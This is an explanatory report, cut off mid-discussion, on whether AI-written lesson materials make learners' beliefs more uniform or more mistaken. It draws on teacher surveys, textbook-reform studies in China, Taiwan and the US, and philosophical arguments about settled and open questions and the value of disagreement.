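# Whether teaching materials written by AI models homogenize or distort what learners believe

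## What model-written teaching materials are and who uses them

Model-written teaching materials are texts, images and exercises that a generative AI model drafts wholly or mostly, whether or not a teacher edits them afterwards. The text usually comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Teachers use these programs to write lesson plans, reading passages and quizzes, and publishers have begun to build them into the digital components of their textbooks. This report is about whether learners taught from such materials come to hold more similar or more mistaken beliefs than they otherwise would.

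In an ordinary case, a history teacher needs a reading on how the First World War began for Thursday's class of fourteen-year-olds. She asks a chatbot for one page at that reading level, with five questions at the end. Within a minute she has a tidy page on the alliances, the arms race, nationalism in the Balkans, the assassination at Sarajevo on June 28, 1914, and the July ultimatums. She deletes a sentence and prints thirty copies.

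The date of the assassination is a settled question, meaning that the evidence justifies teaching a single answer as correct. How to divide the blame among Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and the other countries is an open question, and informed historians have disagreed about it for a century. A one-page text can hardly avoid favoring some answer, if only through what it puts first and what it leaves out, and in this case nobody in the classroom chose which answer it favored.

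### How a model produces the page

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the page is complete. Because the draw is random, two teachers who send the same request to the same model will usually get differently worded pages. But both pages come from the same probabilities, so they may well share an outline.

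The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text. This stage alone yields a program that continues a document, which is not quite the same as one that answers a request. A second stage uses human preferences. In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers fit a scoring function r to their choices, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means that raters prefer A about 73% of the time. A lead of three points means about 95%. The developers then train the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. (They also use other models as raters, working from written principles.)

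So what the teacher's page emphasizes depends mainly on what was common in the training text and what raters or written principles rewarded. Both are somewhat related to historical accuracy, but neither is a test of it. Many current products also let the model search the web and work through a problem before it answers. This can help it correct a date, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give each cause of a war.

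A prompt is the text that a model continues. It changes the probabilities for one answer without changing the trained model, so a teacher who asks for "three explanations that historians disagree about" gets a different page from one who asks for "the causes". The prompt normally begins with instructions from the company behind the product about tone, reading level or topics to avoid, and the teacher usually can't see them. A company or government could use these instructions to order a particular emphasis, which would be a prompted slant. A latent slant is a tilt in framing or selection that a model shows without anyone asking for it.

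### Where a person checks the text

The teacher read the Thursday handout before any pupils did, and could have rewritten it or thrown it away. Most teachers seem to work this way, using general chatbots rather than specialist school software. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports survey data from Teacher Tapp, an app that questions thousands of teachers in England every day, and finds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot dominate even among frequent users. Teachers also use AI to adapt existing text. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* covers about 87,000 American educators, the most active 5% of users of one specialist product, and lists a "Text Rewriter" for existing passages among the most used tools. A rewritten passage is a borderline case because a person chose the content, but the model chose the words and possibly what to drop.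 *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some teachers now generate material for younger pupils too, in the form of the simple "decodable" texts that go with phonics lessons.

It is harder to say who has checked what in publishers' products. In September 2026 EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews American school curricula, published *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials*, a scan of ten providers: four of the country's largest publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies. The scan relies entirely on what the companies have made public and does not test any product. All ten advertise, in some form, that AI supports teachers and does not replace them, but EdReports could not establish that all of them require a teacher to approve the output.

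Only one of the ten cites third-party evidence that its AI feature improves student outcomes. Two name an independent evaluator for the feature, but one of those evaluations is a certificate for bias and transparency, which doesn't measure whether pupils learn. Several companies show research on the older product they added the AI to, sometimes on the same web page that sells the new feature. Schools therefore can't tell from the published record whether the features are good. They also have fewer places to look since Common Sense Media, which had rated more than 2,800 products for learning potential, paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on AI risks.

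Companies often do not disclose which model runs inside a product, and this may be the more important gap for the question of homogenization. EdReports found that product pages tend to suggest an in-house system, while the technical documents sometimes point to a licensed one. Two competing workbooks could therefore draw on the same model without any buyer knowing, and a mistake in that model could turn up in both. A mistake that reaches many learners because their materials have a common source is called a shared error. Schools do not always know even that a product uses a model. Apfel's article *Study*, for the news site EdSurge, quotes Matt Moyer, an elementary school principal in Pennsylvania, who learned that some tools his school already used "had AI built in that we simply hadn't been told about". Authors can also use a model before a publisher sees the manuscript. Kenyan publishers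 told Osano, in *Publishers sound alarm over AI-generated textbooks*, that they increasingly meet authors who rely on AI to generate content.

Models also write text live for individual pupils, such as tutoring replies or practice passages on demand. No adult reads this text before the pupil does, and often none reads it later. It also tends to escape official review, because families choose many of these tools themselves or pupils find them free online. Utecht (2026) reports in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* that New York City has suspended AI tools meant for pupils' own use in every grade up to the 8th for the 2026–27 school year. The suspension covers about 600,000 children. The city has announced nothing similar for teachers, so these pupils may still get handouts that a model wrote.

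### How many teachers and pupils use them

About six in ten American teachers now use AI in their work, and the share seems to have stopped rising. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 59% of K–12 educators had used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year, roughly the same share as Gallup found the year before. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) gives the EdWeek Research Center's figures as 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) describes use over the past year as steady.

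Other surveys give quite different numbers. For the 2024–25 school year, the research organization RAND found that 53% of core-subject teachers used AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found 85% among teachers in general for the same year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The numbers probably differ partly because the surveys define use differently. For example, Gallup's latest question counted adaptive learning systems as well as chatbots, and not every survey counts a teacher who tried a chatbot once.

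In England, survey estimates of AI use can vary greatly with the wording of the question. Only 12% of Teacher Tapp's respondents in late 2025 had never used AI for schoolwork, yet in the same year's Technology in Schools Survey, according to TechRound, 44% used generative AI "at least sometimes". Across richer countries, OECD's *Teaching for today's world* found that about one teacher in three used AI, with around 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 20% in France and Japan. Those figures date from 2024 and are surely too low by now. Of the teachers who used AI, 69% generated lesson plans with it, according to an OECD release (2025).

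None of these figures measures what pupils read, but a Teacher Tapp question about teachers' most recent lesson comes closest. It found that 14% had used AI to plan the lesson and 1% had planned it entirely with AI. If those lessons were typical, a pupil with 25 lessons a week had three or four planned partly or wholly with AI, including about one a month planned entirely with it. This estimate is rough, the data are about a year old and cover one country, and some of the planning will never have reached pupils as text. Even so, it suggests much less exposure than the headline figures do. American figures for specific tasks also suggest limited exposure. Ash reports in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that a third of teachers used AI to make worksheets or activities at least once a month in 2024–25.

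Teachers mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check AI-written materials. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers in February and March 2026. In that survey, 18% had received formal guidance on using AI, 34% had received no guidance at all, and the rest had received only informal advice. Among teachers who had formal guidance on making student materials, 69% said it encouraged them to use AI.

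Pupils also use the models directly, and this use has grown more recently. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports RAND's finding that the share of American students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, with most of the increase coming from school pupils. The Pew Research Center found that 54% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 use chatbots for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Chatbots' live explanations may now reach more pupils than AI-planned lessons do, though nobody seems to have compared how much text pupils read from each.

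### When one company supplies a whole school system

Most of this adoption happens one teacher or one family at a time, but a few governments have made agreements with AI companies. In February 2025, OpenAI and the Estonian government announced that ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, would go to the country's secondary schools, beginning with the 10th and 11th grades that September. In November 2025, Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a national pilot that gave teachers access to Claude for preparing lessons. The next month, xAI and the government of El Salvador announced the largest plan, which would bring xAI's Grok chatbot to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. These announcements describe access to the chatbots, not how much teachers and pupils use them.

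When schools use different models, one model's error or slant reaches only some pupils. National chatbots matter because they remove this accidental protection. But they should be compared with what pupils would otherwise have used, which in many countries was a single state-approved history textbook. A national chatbot is not obviously more uniform than that. It is harder to inspect, because a critic can read the whole textbook before term starts but can't read in advance what a model will write for a million pupils.

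### Two claims and three levels

Critics of model-written teaching materials make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the materials homogenize, meaning that they reduce the variety of texts, ideas or beliefs across a group compared with a stated alternative. The other is that they distort, meaning that they shift learners' beliefs away from the truth or, on an open question, away from a fair account of the evidence and the positions. Each claim can be about the texts, what one learner takes from them, or how beliefs vary across a population. Evidence at one of these levels doesn't settle the claim at the others, though people often cite it as if it did.

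Suppose thirty classes of equal size study why war broke out in 1914. Ten teachers hand out a page that blames Germany, ten blame the alliance system, and ten blame the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. The pupils believe what they read, so a third of them accept each explanation. Then all thirty teachers switch to one model and receive nearly identical pages that present the three explanations fairly, and every class splits evenly among them. A third of all pupils still accept each explanation, but they now disagree within classes rather than between them. If the shared page had instead presented the alliance system as the main cause, and the pupils had believed it, the variety of belief would have collapsed. The handouts are equally uniform in both cases, so comparing them alone would not show whether pupils' beliefs had become less varied.

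Inferring effects on a population from effects on individual learners can also go wrong. Suppose three pupils think a certain false statement is 20%, 50% and 80% likely to be true, and after reading a page they say 30%, 60% and 90%. Each is now further from the truth, but they disagree as much as before. If the page had instead moved them to 40%, 50% and 60%, the gap between the highest and the lowest would have shrunk by two-thirds and the average would not have changed. An experiment that reports only the average change would show ten percentage points of harm in the first case and no effect in the second.

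## How much teaching materials change what students believe

Teaching materials can homogenize or distort pupils' beliefs only if pupils come to believe some of what they read. The best evidence on whether they do comes from textbooks written by people. Governments sometimes replace a textbook all at once, which lets researchers compare pupils who used the old book with pupils who used the new one.

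### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks in its senior high schools, with the stated aim of shaping students' political views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this worked. Its comparison of the old and new books found that mentions of "election" rose from 2 to 120 and "democracy" from 11 to 282, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The new books taught that markets left to themselves lead to waste and instability, and that political participation stays orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party. The syllabus for the gaokao, the college entrance exam, changed to match.

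In the spring of 2013 the researchers emailed a survey to every undergraduate at Peking University. They analyzed answers from 1,954 students, who had entered high school in 29 provinces between 2006 and 2009. About two-thirds had used the new books. The survey showed students pictures of the old and new covers, and around 94% picked the one their province would have used for their entry year.

The table gives the main effects, mostly in standard deviations, which measure how much students differ from one another. An effect of 0.25 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Researchers usually take an effect seriously when it is at least about twice its standard error.

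| Outcome | Effect of the new books | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | 0.09 |
| Belief that officials are honest and civic-minded | +0.16 | 0.07 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | 0.07 |
| Doubt about unconstrained democracy | +0.16 | 0.09 |
| Skepticism about free markets | +8.7 percentage points | 4.1 |
| Sense of a shared multi-ethnic identity | +0.06 | 0.08 |
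| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Political activity | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| Avoidance of stocks and bonds | +0.21 | 0.07 |

The government achieved much of what it wanted on students' political and economic views, but little on their sense of identity. Their concern for the environment either stayed the same or fell, contrary to the government's aim. That may be because the new books contained little about it. The term "environmental protection" appeared only four times.

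The students' answers suggest that the books did more than teach them which answers to give. Their answers covered the whole scale, and on trust in local government the most common answer was 3 out of 5 under both sets of books, although more students chose 4. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not change, which also suggests that the books affected specific beliefs. The books may still have taught some students which opinions are safe to express.

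Cantoni and colleagues also calculate a persuasion rate, meaning the share of people without a view who adopt it because of the material:

persuasion rate = effect of the material / share who would not hold the view without it

For example, the books raised skepticism about markets by 8.7 percentage points. About 36% of students would not have been skeptics without the books, so the books persuaded about 24% of those students. The median persuasion rate across all the questions was 8%. Earlier research on Fox News found rates of 3 to 8%, so a textbook seems to persuade at least as well as a partisan television channel.

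### What the timing can and cannot show

Students who used the new books were younger and came from different provinces than those who used the old ones, so simply comparing the two groups would show little about the books' effect. Provinces switched in different years, which helps separate the effect of the books from those of age and province. Each province switched sharply, so students who started high school there one year apart could have entirely different books for all three years.

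Suppose that average trust in officials rises from 3.2 to 3.5 between two year groups in a province that switches, and from 3.4 to 3.5 in a province that doesn't. The second province suggests that trust would have risen by 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect of the books is 0.2. Cantoni and colleagues do this for all the provinces at once, with the equation

y = γ(year group) + δ(province) + β × New + error

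where y is a student's attitude, New is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the others, and β is the effect. The γ terms absorb anything that affected a whole year group nationally, and the δ terms absorb lasting differences between provinces.

This comparison works only if attitudes would have followed parallel trends without the reform. The timing of the switch was not random, since provinces switched when they had trained their teachers, and richer provinces tended to go earlier. Anything else that arrived with the books and affected only the new year groups would spoil the comparison. A local corruption scandal would not necessarily do so, because it would affect neighboring year groups about equally. Cantoni and colleagues looked for signs of such a problem and found little. Attitudes were not already drifting in the government's direction before the switch, and school spending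 did not explain the results.

Some of the results are less certain than others, though. When the researchers let each province have its own trend, the effect on trust barely changed, but the effect on seeing China as democratic fell from 0.21 to 0.12 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Allowing for possible similarities among students from the same province raised the p-value for trust (the probability of an effect at least this large if the books did nothing) from 0.006 to 0.062.

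Staggered designs have a further problem when effects change over time. The standard equation partly uses provinces that have already switched as a comparison for those that switch later. If the early provinces are still changing because of the reform, the equation subtracts some of the effect it should measure. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) reanalyzes 49 political science studies that used this kind of equation. Newer methods gave broadly similar results, but the estimates varied a lot and many of the studies had too little data to be reliable. In a comment on a study of school building in Indonesia, Roodman tested for breaks in trend at the time of the program and found that the estimated benefit to wages became imprecise. One method gave slightly negative estimates.

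It is also unclear how well Peking University's students represent other students. They are very good at learning what is in textbooks, which could make the effects unusually large, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make them harder to persuade. Only 18.6% of undergraduates answered the survey. A follow-up survey reached 347 students who hadn't, and its estimates had the same sign as the originals for eight of the twelve outcomes, but the sample was too small to show much more.

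### Evolution in American schools

*Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) used a similar design to study a settled question, whereas the Chinese reform mostly concerned open ones. American states publish standards for what pupils should learn in science, and publishers match their textbooks to them. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded the coverage of evolution in their standards and 15 reduced it.

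Pupils who went to high school under standards that covered evolution more fully answered more questions about it correctly at the end of school and were more likely to accept it as adults. Education Next's *The Costs of Canceling Darwin* puts the difference in acceptance between comprehensive coverage and none at 33 percentage points, which is much larger than the Chinese results. Comprehensive coverage also raised the chance of working in the life sciences by 23% compared with none, but that is only four more people in every 10,000.

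Arold's checks are unusually good because the subject is so narrow. The reforms did not affect knowledge of other science, religious belief or political attitudes, which should also have changed if a state were simply becoming more secular or better at teaching science. The reforms also had no effect on what pupils knew about evolution in private schools, which have never had to follow the standards. The results held up under a newer method designed for effects that change over time.

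The size of the effect needs more caution because the estimate compares the two ends of a scale, and a typical reform presumably moved a state only part of the way. Arold's persuasion rate of 79% also looks too high. It seems to come from dividing 33 points by the roughly 42% of the whole sample who did not accept evolution. That share would have been larger among people who had learned nothing about evolution at school, which would make the persuasion rate lower.

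### Two history reforms in Taiwan

Taiwan changed its junior high school history textbooks in September 1997. The old books had 16 pages on Taiwan and treated it as part of Chinese history, while the new ones had 116 pages and a Taiwanese point of view. Because the school year depends on birthdays, children born in August 1984 used the old books and those born in September used the new ones. *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) compares people born on either side of that cutoff. This regression discontinuity design relies on people born a few weeks apart being otherwise alike.

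At around age 20, 61% of people who had used the old textbooks called themselves only Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both. The share was 18 points higher among those who had used the new textbooks, a persuasion rate of 46%. Views on whether Taiwan should be independent hardly changed. By about age 30, the difference in identity had disappeared because people who had used the old textbooks had become just as likely to call themselves only Taiwanese. The new textbooks seem to have brought forward a change that was happening across Taiwan anyway.

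However, the 18-point estimate may be too fragile to put much weight on. Hong and Lyu report in *Not Always a Panacea* that it changes sign if one chooses the range of birth dates by the usual statistical rule instead of using the wider range that Chen and colleagues prefer.

Hong and Lyu's own study concerns a 2006 reform that gave Taiwanese history a separate place in the academic high school curriculum. They used a 2013 survey that asked people to rate how Taiwanese and how Chinese they felt, on separate scales from 0 to 10. They compared academic pupils before and after the reform with people who had not taken the academic track, whose history courses had not changed in this way. The new curriculum strengthened both identities, although the government had wanted to strengthen only the Taiwanese one. Pupils who used it also cared more about questions of identity and looked at more media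 about both Taiwan and China. The main sample had only 327 people, 59 of whom had used the new curriculum, so these results are suggestive at best. Still, they are a reason to consider that pupils may respond to a slanted textbook by looking at other sources.

### Civics lessons that changed knowledge but not attitudes

None of these reforms was a randomized experiment. Green, Aronow and colleagues (2011) ran one in *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties?*, with more than 1,000 students in 59 classrooms at ten American high schools. Some classes took their normal civics course, while others took the same course plus 21 lessons on the Bill of Rights. The added lessons took about six weeks and used court cases and discussion to explain rights such as free speech and due process.

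The extra lessons clearly increased students' knowledge of civil liberties but had no detectable effect on whether they supported those liberties for unpopular groups. One and two years later, the extra knowledge was fading and support had still not changed. Green and colleagues also mention a small randomized study at a high school in Long Beach, California, where clubs and practical civic work had no significant effect on political knowledge or tolerance.

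This is good evidence that teaching people about a principle needn't make them support it, but weaker evidence that civics courses do nothing. The comparison classes usually covered the Bill of Rights too, so the experiment measured the effect of teaching more about it. Teachers also completed only about 16 of the 21 lessons in full, on average.

### Why some materials persuade more than others

Exams are one plausible reason. Pupils in China had to learn the new politics material for university admission, and the effect on trust was larger among humanities students (0.45), who were tested on it in the gaokao, than among science students (0.30), who took a less important test, though this difference could be due to chance. In Taiwan, the 1997 books affected only academic pupils, who were preparing for harder entrance exams and probably studied the books more closely. But pupils in Taiwan's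 2006 reform also had exams, and their views did not change as the government intended.

Access to rival sources does not always weaken a textbook's influence. The textbook affected Chinese students who followed foreign media about as much as those who did not, even though the former could easily find other accounts of Chinese politics. Perhaps they didn't look for other accounts of the topics in the textbook. Hong and Lyu's pupils apparently did look, and the public argument about the curriculum may have prompted them. But the 1997 reform also caused a public argument, with 341 articles in four newspapers over about two months, so public argument can't be the whole explanation.

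Families do not reliably cancel out what a school teaches. The effects in China were similar whether or not a student's parents belonged to the Communist Party. In Taiwan, the 1997 books had more effect on pupils from families and neighborhoods where fewer people felt exclusively Taiwanese. This may be because a book can only change the views of people who don't already agree with it. Religion is a harder case, since an evangelical upbringing strongly predicts rejection of evolution. GlobeNewswire's *Fewer scientists more skepticism of science in states that limit evolution instruction* (2022) reports that the effects Arold found varied with religious upbringing and were largest for adults who were Black or grew up in urban areas.

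A text's effect may also depend on the teacher, who can endorse it, argue with it or skip it. Moore and Cotner (2008) found that college students who remembered creationism in their high school biology classes gave more creationist answers than those who remembered only evolution. Students who remembered neither came in between. This fits the idea that a teacher's framing lasts, but the study relies on memory, and creationist students might be more likely to remember lessons that agreed with them. Berkman and Plutzer, who surveyed American biology teachers about how they handle evolution, expected teachers to have trouble putting new science standards into practice. Arold's estimates already include whatever teachers did with the standards, whereas an experiment in which someone reads a page alone leaves out the teacher's influence.

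The biggest difference between the successful reforms and the American civics trial may be that the reforms replaced one account with another, for a year or more, while the trial added detail to an account students already knew. The studies also measured different kinds of outcomes. Accepting evolution is close to knowing what the biology lesson said, whereas defending the rights of a group one dislikes takes more than knowing facts about the Constitution.

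### Textbooks were uniform and slanted before AI

These studies also show that teaching materials written by people can be uniform or slanted. Every Chinese province except Shanghai used the same politics textbooks before and after the reform. Xu (2025) describes a further move to unified history textbooks in 2017. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, history teaching in Taiwan from the 1950s to the 1980s concentrated on China's past glories and barely covered Taiwan.

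Scientists had agreed on evolution within a few decades of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), yet only a quarter of the American biology textbooks published between 1900 and 1919 mentioned it, and none covered human evolution. A school that replaced a textbook that omitted evolution with an accurate AI-written chapter on it would have made its pupils' beliefs more accurate and, in time, probably more alike.

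So the effect that matters is a difference:

effect of switching = beliefs after the model-written material − beliefs after the comparator

If a textbook leaves 50% of pupils with a false belief and a model-written page leaves 40% with it, switching to the page helps, even though the page still spreads the error. Replacing a careful teacher's own handout with a model-written page can easily leave more pupils with a false belief.

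### What this suggests about model-written materials

The evidence suggests that slanted teaching materials can influence what pupils believe, but it gives little reason to expect large effects from occasional handouts. Suppose that the 14% of lessons planned with AI in Teacher Tapp's English survey all used materials as slanted as China's politics books. If the effect grew in proportion to exposure, trust in officials would change by about 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035 standard deviations. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, which most surveys would not detect. A latent slant is probably also weaker than one designed by a ministry.

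This calculation is only a rough guide. It treats a lesson that a teacher planned with AI as if pupils had read model-written text throughout. Effects may not grow in proportion to exposure, especially if the same slant turns up in history, geography and a chatbot's homework help. Pupils may check a chatbot less carefully than a politics textbook they know comes from the government, or they may take it less seriously because it won't determine their exam results. The comparator also varies from school to school, so no single figure can be subtracted for all of them. A trial that gave some classes model-written materials and others their usual ones could measure the difference directly.

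The same average shift can also make beliefs either more or less alike, depending on where they started. If we take the Taiwanese estimate at face value and count everyone as either "Taiwanese only" or not, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who answer "Taiwanese only". Raising p from 61% to 79% lowers the probability of disagreement from about 48% to 33%. But if the same books had raised p from 21% to 39%, the probability of disagreement would have risen from about 33% to 48%. A textbook that pushes everyone towards a view few people hold can therefore make beliefs more varied for a while.

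## When agreement among learners is a loss

Learners' beliefs are homogenized when two randomly chosen learners are less likely to disagree about a question than they would be with the material they would otherwise have used. This is not necessarily harmful. Some children start school believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, and good teaching makes their beliefs less varied by leaving nearly all of them believing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

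Homogenization here is a difference between two ways of teaching the same pupils, not a change between the start and end of a lesson. If a textbook and a page written by a chatbot would each convince 98% of a class that the Earth goes round the Sun, the page hasn't homogenized the pupils' beliefs. If the textbook would have convinced only 80%, the page has homogenized their beliefs, lowering the chance that two pupils disagree from 32% to about 4%, but it has also taught them better.

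### The argument that convergence does harm

To get from more agreement to harm, a critic of model-written materials needs four premises:

1. Pupils who use the materials will agree more than they would have with the comparator.
2. Some of the extra agreement will be on open questions, or on false answers.
3. Disagreement on those questions is worth something to the pupils or to their society.
4. Nothing else about the materials, such as greater accuracy, makes up for losing it.

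Whether AI-written materials would make pupils agree more is an empirical question. Pupils spend much of the school day on subjects like long division, where agreement is the aim, so critics who consider agreement a loss have to identify the specific open questions or mistakes that concern them.

It is less obvious that disagreement has any value. When a class splits evenly because half the students misread the page, it gains nothing from the disagreement. Even if disagreement is valuable, a page that slightly reduces it may also correct many errors.

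### How to tell settled questions from open ones

Philosophers of education have mostly argued about the epistemic criterion, a test that Michael Hand defended in 2008. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, summarizes it roughly as follows. If people know a claim to be true, a lesson about it must teach it as true. If they don't know it but it is a live option, the teacher may present it as possibly true, without trying to persuade anyone either way. Hand calls teaching that aims to persuade "directive". On this test, the number of people who disagree is irrelevant, since otherwise a few Holocaust deniers could make the Holocaust an open question.

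Hand's main arguments are about rationality. If a teacher stays neutral when the evidence is decisive, pupils may get the idea that evidence doesn't settle what to believe. And a teacher who pushes a belief when the evidence is indecisive must rely on something other than evidence, which is indoctrination. Tillson rejects both arguments. Pupils may instead think the teacher is withholding the answer so that they will work it out, as Warnick and Smith point out. And a teacher can persuade pupils of a disputed view with good reasons that fall short of proof.

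Tillson still accepts the criterion for "momentous" claims, where being wrong or uninformed has serious consequences, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer. Other critics want to change or drop the criterion. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think political questions sometimes need a separate test, based on whether a question is live in actual politics. Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers endorse a view, give their reasons and ask pupils to think about why it might be wrong. Sætra argues in *Teaching Controversial Issues* (2019) that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand reviews the objections and still defends the criterion.

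One of these disputes is especially relevant to worksheets. Hand defines directive teaching by what the teacher intends. Suppose a model-written worksheet on the outbreak of war in 1914 has an answer key that accepts only "the alliance system" as the main cause. Nobody intended to persuade pupils of this, so by Hand's definition nobody has taught it directively. Tillson thinks it is wrong to act in ways consistent with imparting a disputed belief, whatever the intention, and counts marking an answer correct as one such act. That version of the criterion fits the worksheet case much better.

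### Evolution, the First World War and meat

Evolution is an easy case for the epistemic criterion because the evidence settles the question, although it would be a hard one for any test based on public opinion, since many Americans reject it. Learning Forward's *Learning to teach controversial issues* (2022) lists common ancestry with apes as a settled controversial issue, alongside women's right to vote. Settled questions can still be worth discussing. Hand's *Moral education in the community of inquiry* includes examples such as mathematical proofs and confirmed scientific hypotheses, whose justification pupils can investigate for themselves.

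The causes of the First World War are closer to what the philosopher Emily Robertson calls disagreements solely among experts, which the U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes as lacking the public stakes and strong emotions that surround evolution. In 1961 the historian Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on Germany's leaders, and in 2012 Christopher Clark spread it more widely. Some answers are still wrong, so a page that stopped pupils believing that Belgium started the war would make their beliefs less varied without doing any harm.

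Eating meat is a harder case, because people disagree about whether the question is open. Hand lists "do not eat meat" as a controversial moral standard, meaning the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. But some philosophers think animal suffering settles the matter, and plenty of farmers would say it is settled the other way. Sowey and Lockrobin, who both work in philosophy education, warn that teachers will sometimes mistake controversial standards for uncontroversial ones. In *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry* (2020), Philip Cam goes further and would start by treating such matters as controversial, because arguments that seem decisive to us may look to other people like excuses for our local customs.

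Hand replies that presenting a well-justified standard, such as not cheating, as an open question deceives pupils. Hand (2020) later also denies that sorting moral standards is too demanding for teachers. Hand seems right about cheating, but Cam's caution fits the question of eating meat better. Teachers who sort questions for themselves will at least make different mistakes, whereas a few widely used AI models could spread the same misjudgment about meat to thousands of classrooms.

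### Why disagreement might be worth having

The epistemic criterion is about how to teach an open question, and it doesn't imply that pupils should end up divided. A class could study three explanations of the war carefully and then all prefer the same one. To call that a loss, we need a reason to value disagreement itself.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic reasons why agreement can be a loss. An unpopular opinion may be true, or contain some truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget why they hold the true one. Mill feared that a general state education would make people alike, and wanted any state schools to be one among many competing experiments.

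Mill thought people need to hear arguments from those who actually believe them, and that it isn't enough for a teacher to present the case for a false view no one in the room holds. If he was right, a page that fairly lists three explanations of the war is a poor substitute for a classmate who believes one of them. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* places Robertson and the historian Jonathan Zimmerman in a similar tradition. They argue that discussing controversial issues teaches students to form and assess arguments. This benefit depends on disagreement within a class, so it doesn't help pupils much if the next town believes something different because it uses another textbook.

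Philip Kitcher's 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* applied this kind of reasoning to groups of scientists. Suppose ten researchers can try two approaches to a disease. One has a 60% chance of success if at least six people work on it, and the other has a 30% chance if at least four do. If everyone picks the better approach, the group has a 60% chance of success. If they split six to four, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. All ten could still agree about which approach is more promising, as long as four of them have some reason to work on the other. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher thought that a desire for fame could make science more successful than a pure desire for truth.

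Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example in which differences of opinion matter. Four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better test it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck each gets a result that is 1.5 times as likely from a worse treatment as from a better one. When all four share these results, Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4/9, and their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the treatment is worth testing, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and tested the treatment again.

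Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbors' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

This argument also has good replies. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that having fewer connections helps only under some of the simulation's settings. The idea that groups benefit from a period of disagreement seems more robust. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many apparently different ways of helping groups work by keeping their solutions varied for a while. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups did best when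 their members saw each other's solutions only every third round. On this view, agreement is still the goal, but groups risk reaching it too early.

Pupils also differ from Zollman's researchers. Zollman notes that the researchers get stuck because their beliefs determine what evidence they collect, but historians will keep working in the archives whatever a class believes about 1914. The argument applies better to pupils who later become researchers, or whose first beliefs determine what they ask a chatbot next.

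A society may have another reason to keep some variety, which is that circumstances change. In the theoretical model of *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), people do better in close-knit communities with weak links between them than when they have only strong links. The separate communities keep trying different things, so they notice sooner when the best choice has changed.

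### The dispute over diverse problem solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual problem solvers, because the best tend to search for solutions in similar ways. People have used this result to defend things as different as university admissions policies and democracy.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the computer simulation behind it. The program places random scores from 1 to 100 on a loop of 2,000 points. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher score. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over. Groups of nine random solvers averaged 94.8, compared with 92.5 for groups of the nine best solvers, and did better in 97.6% of runs.

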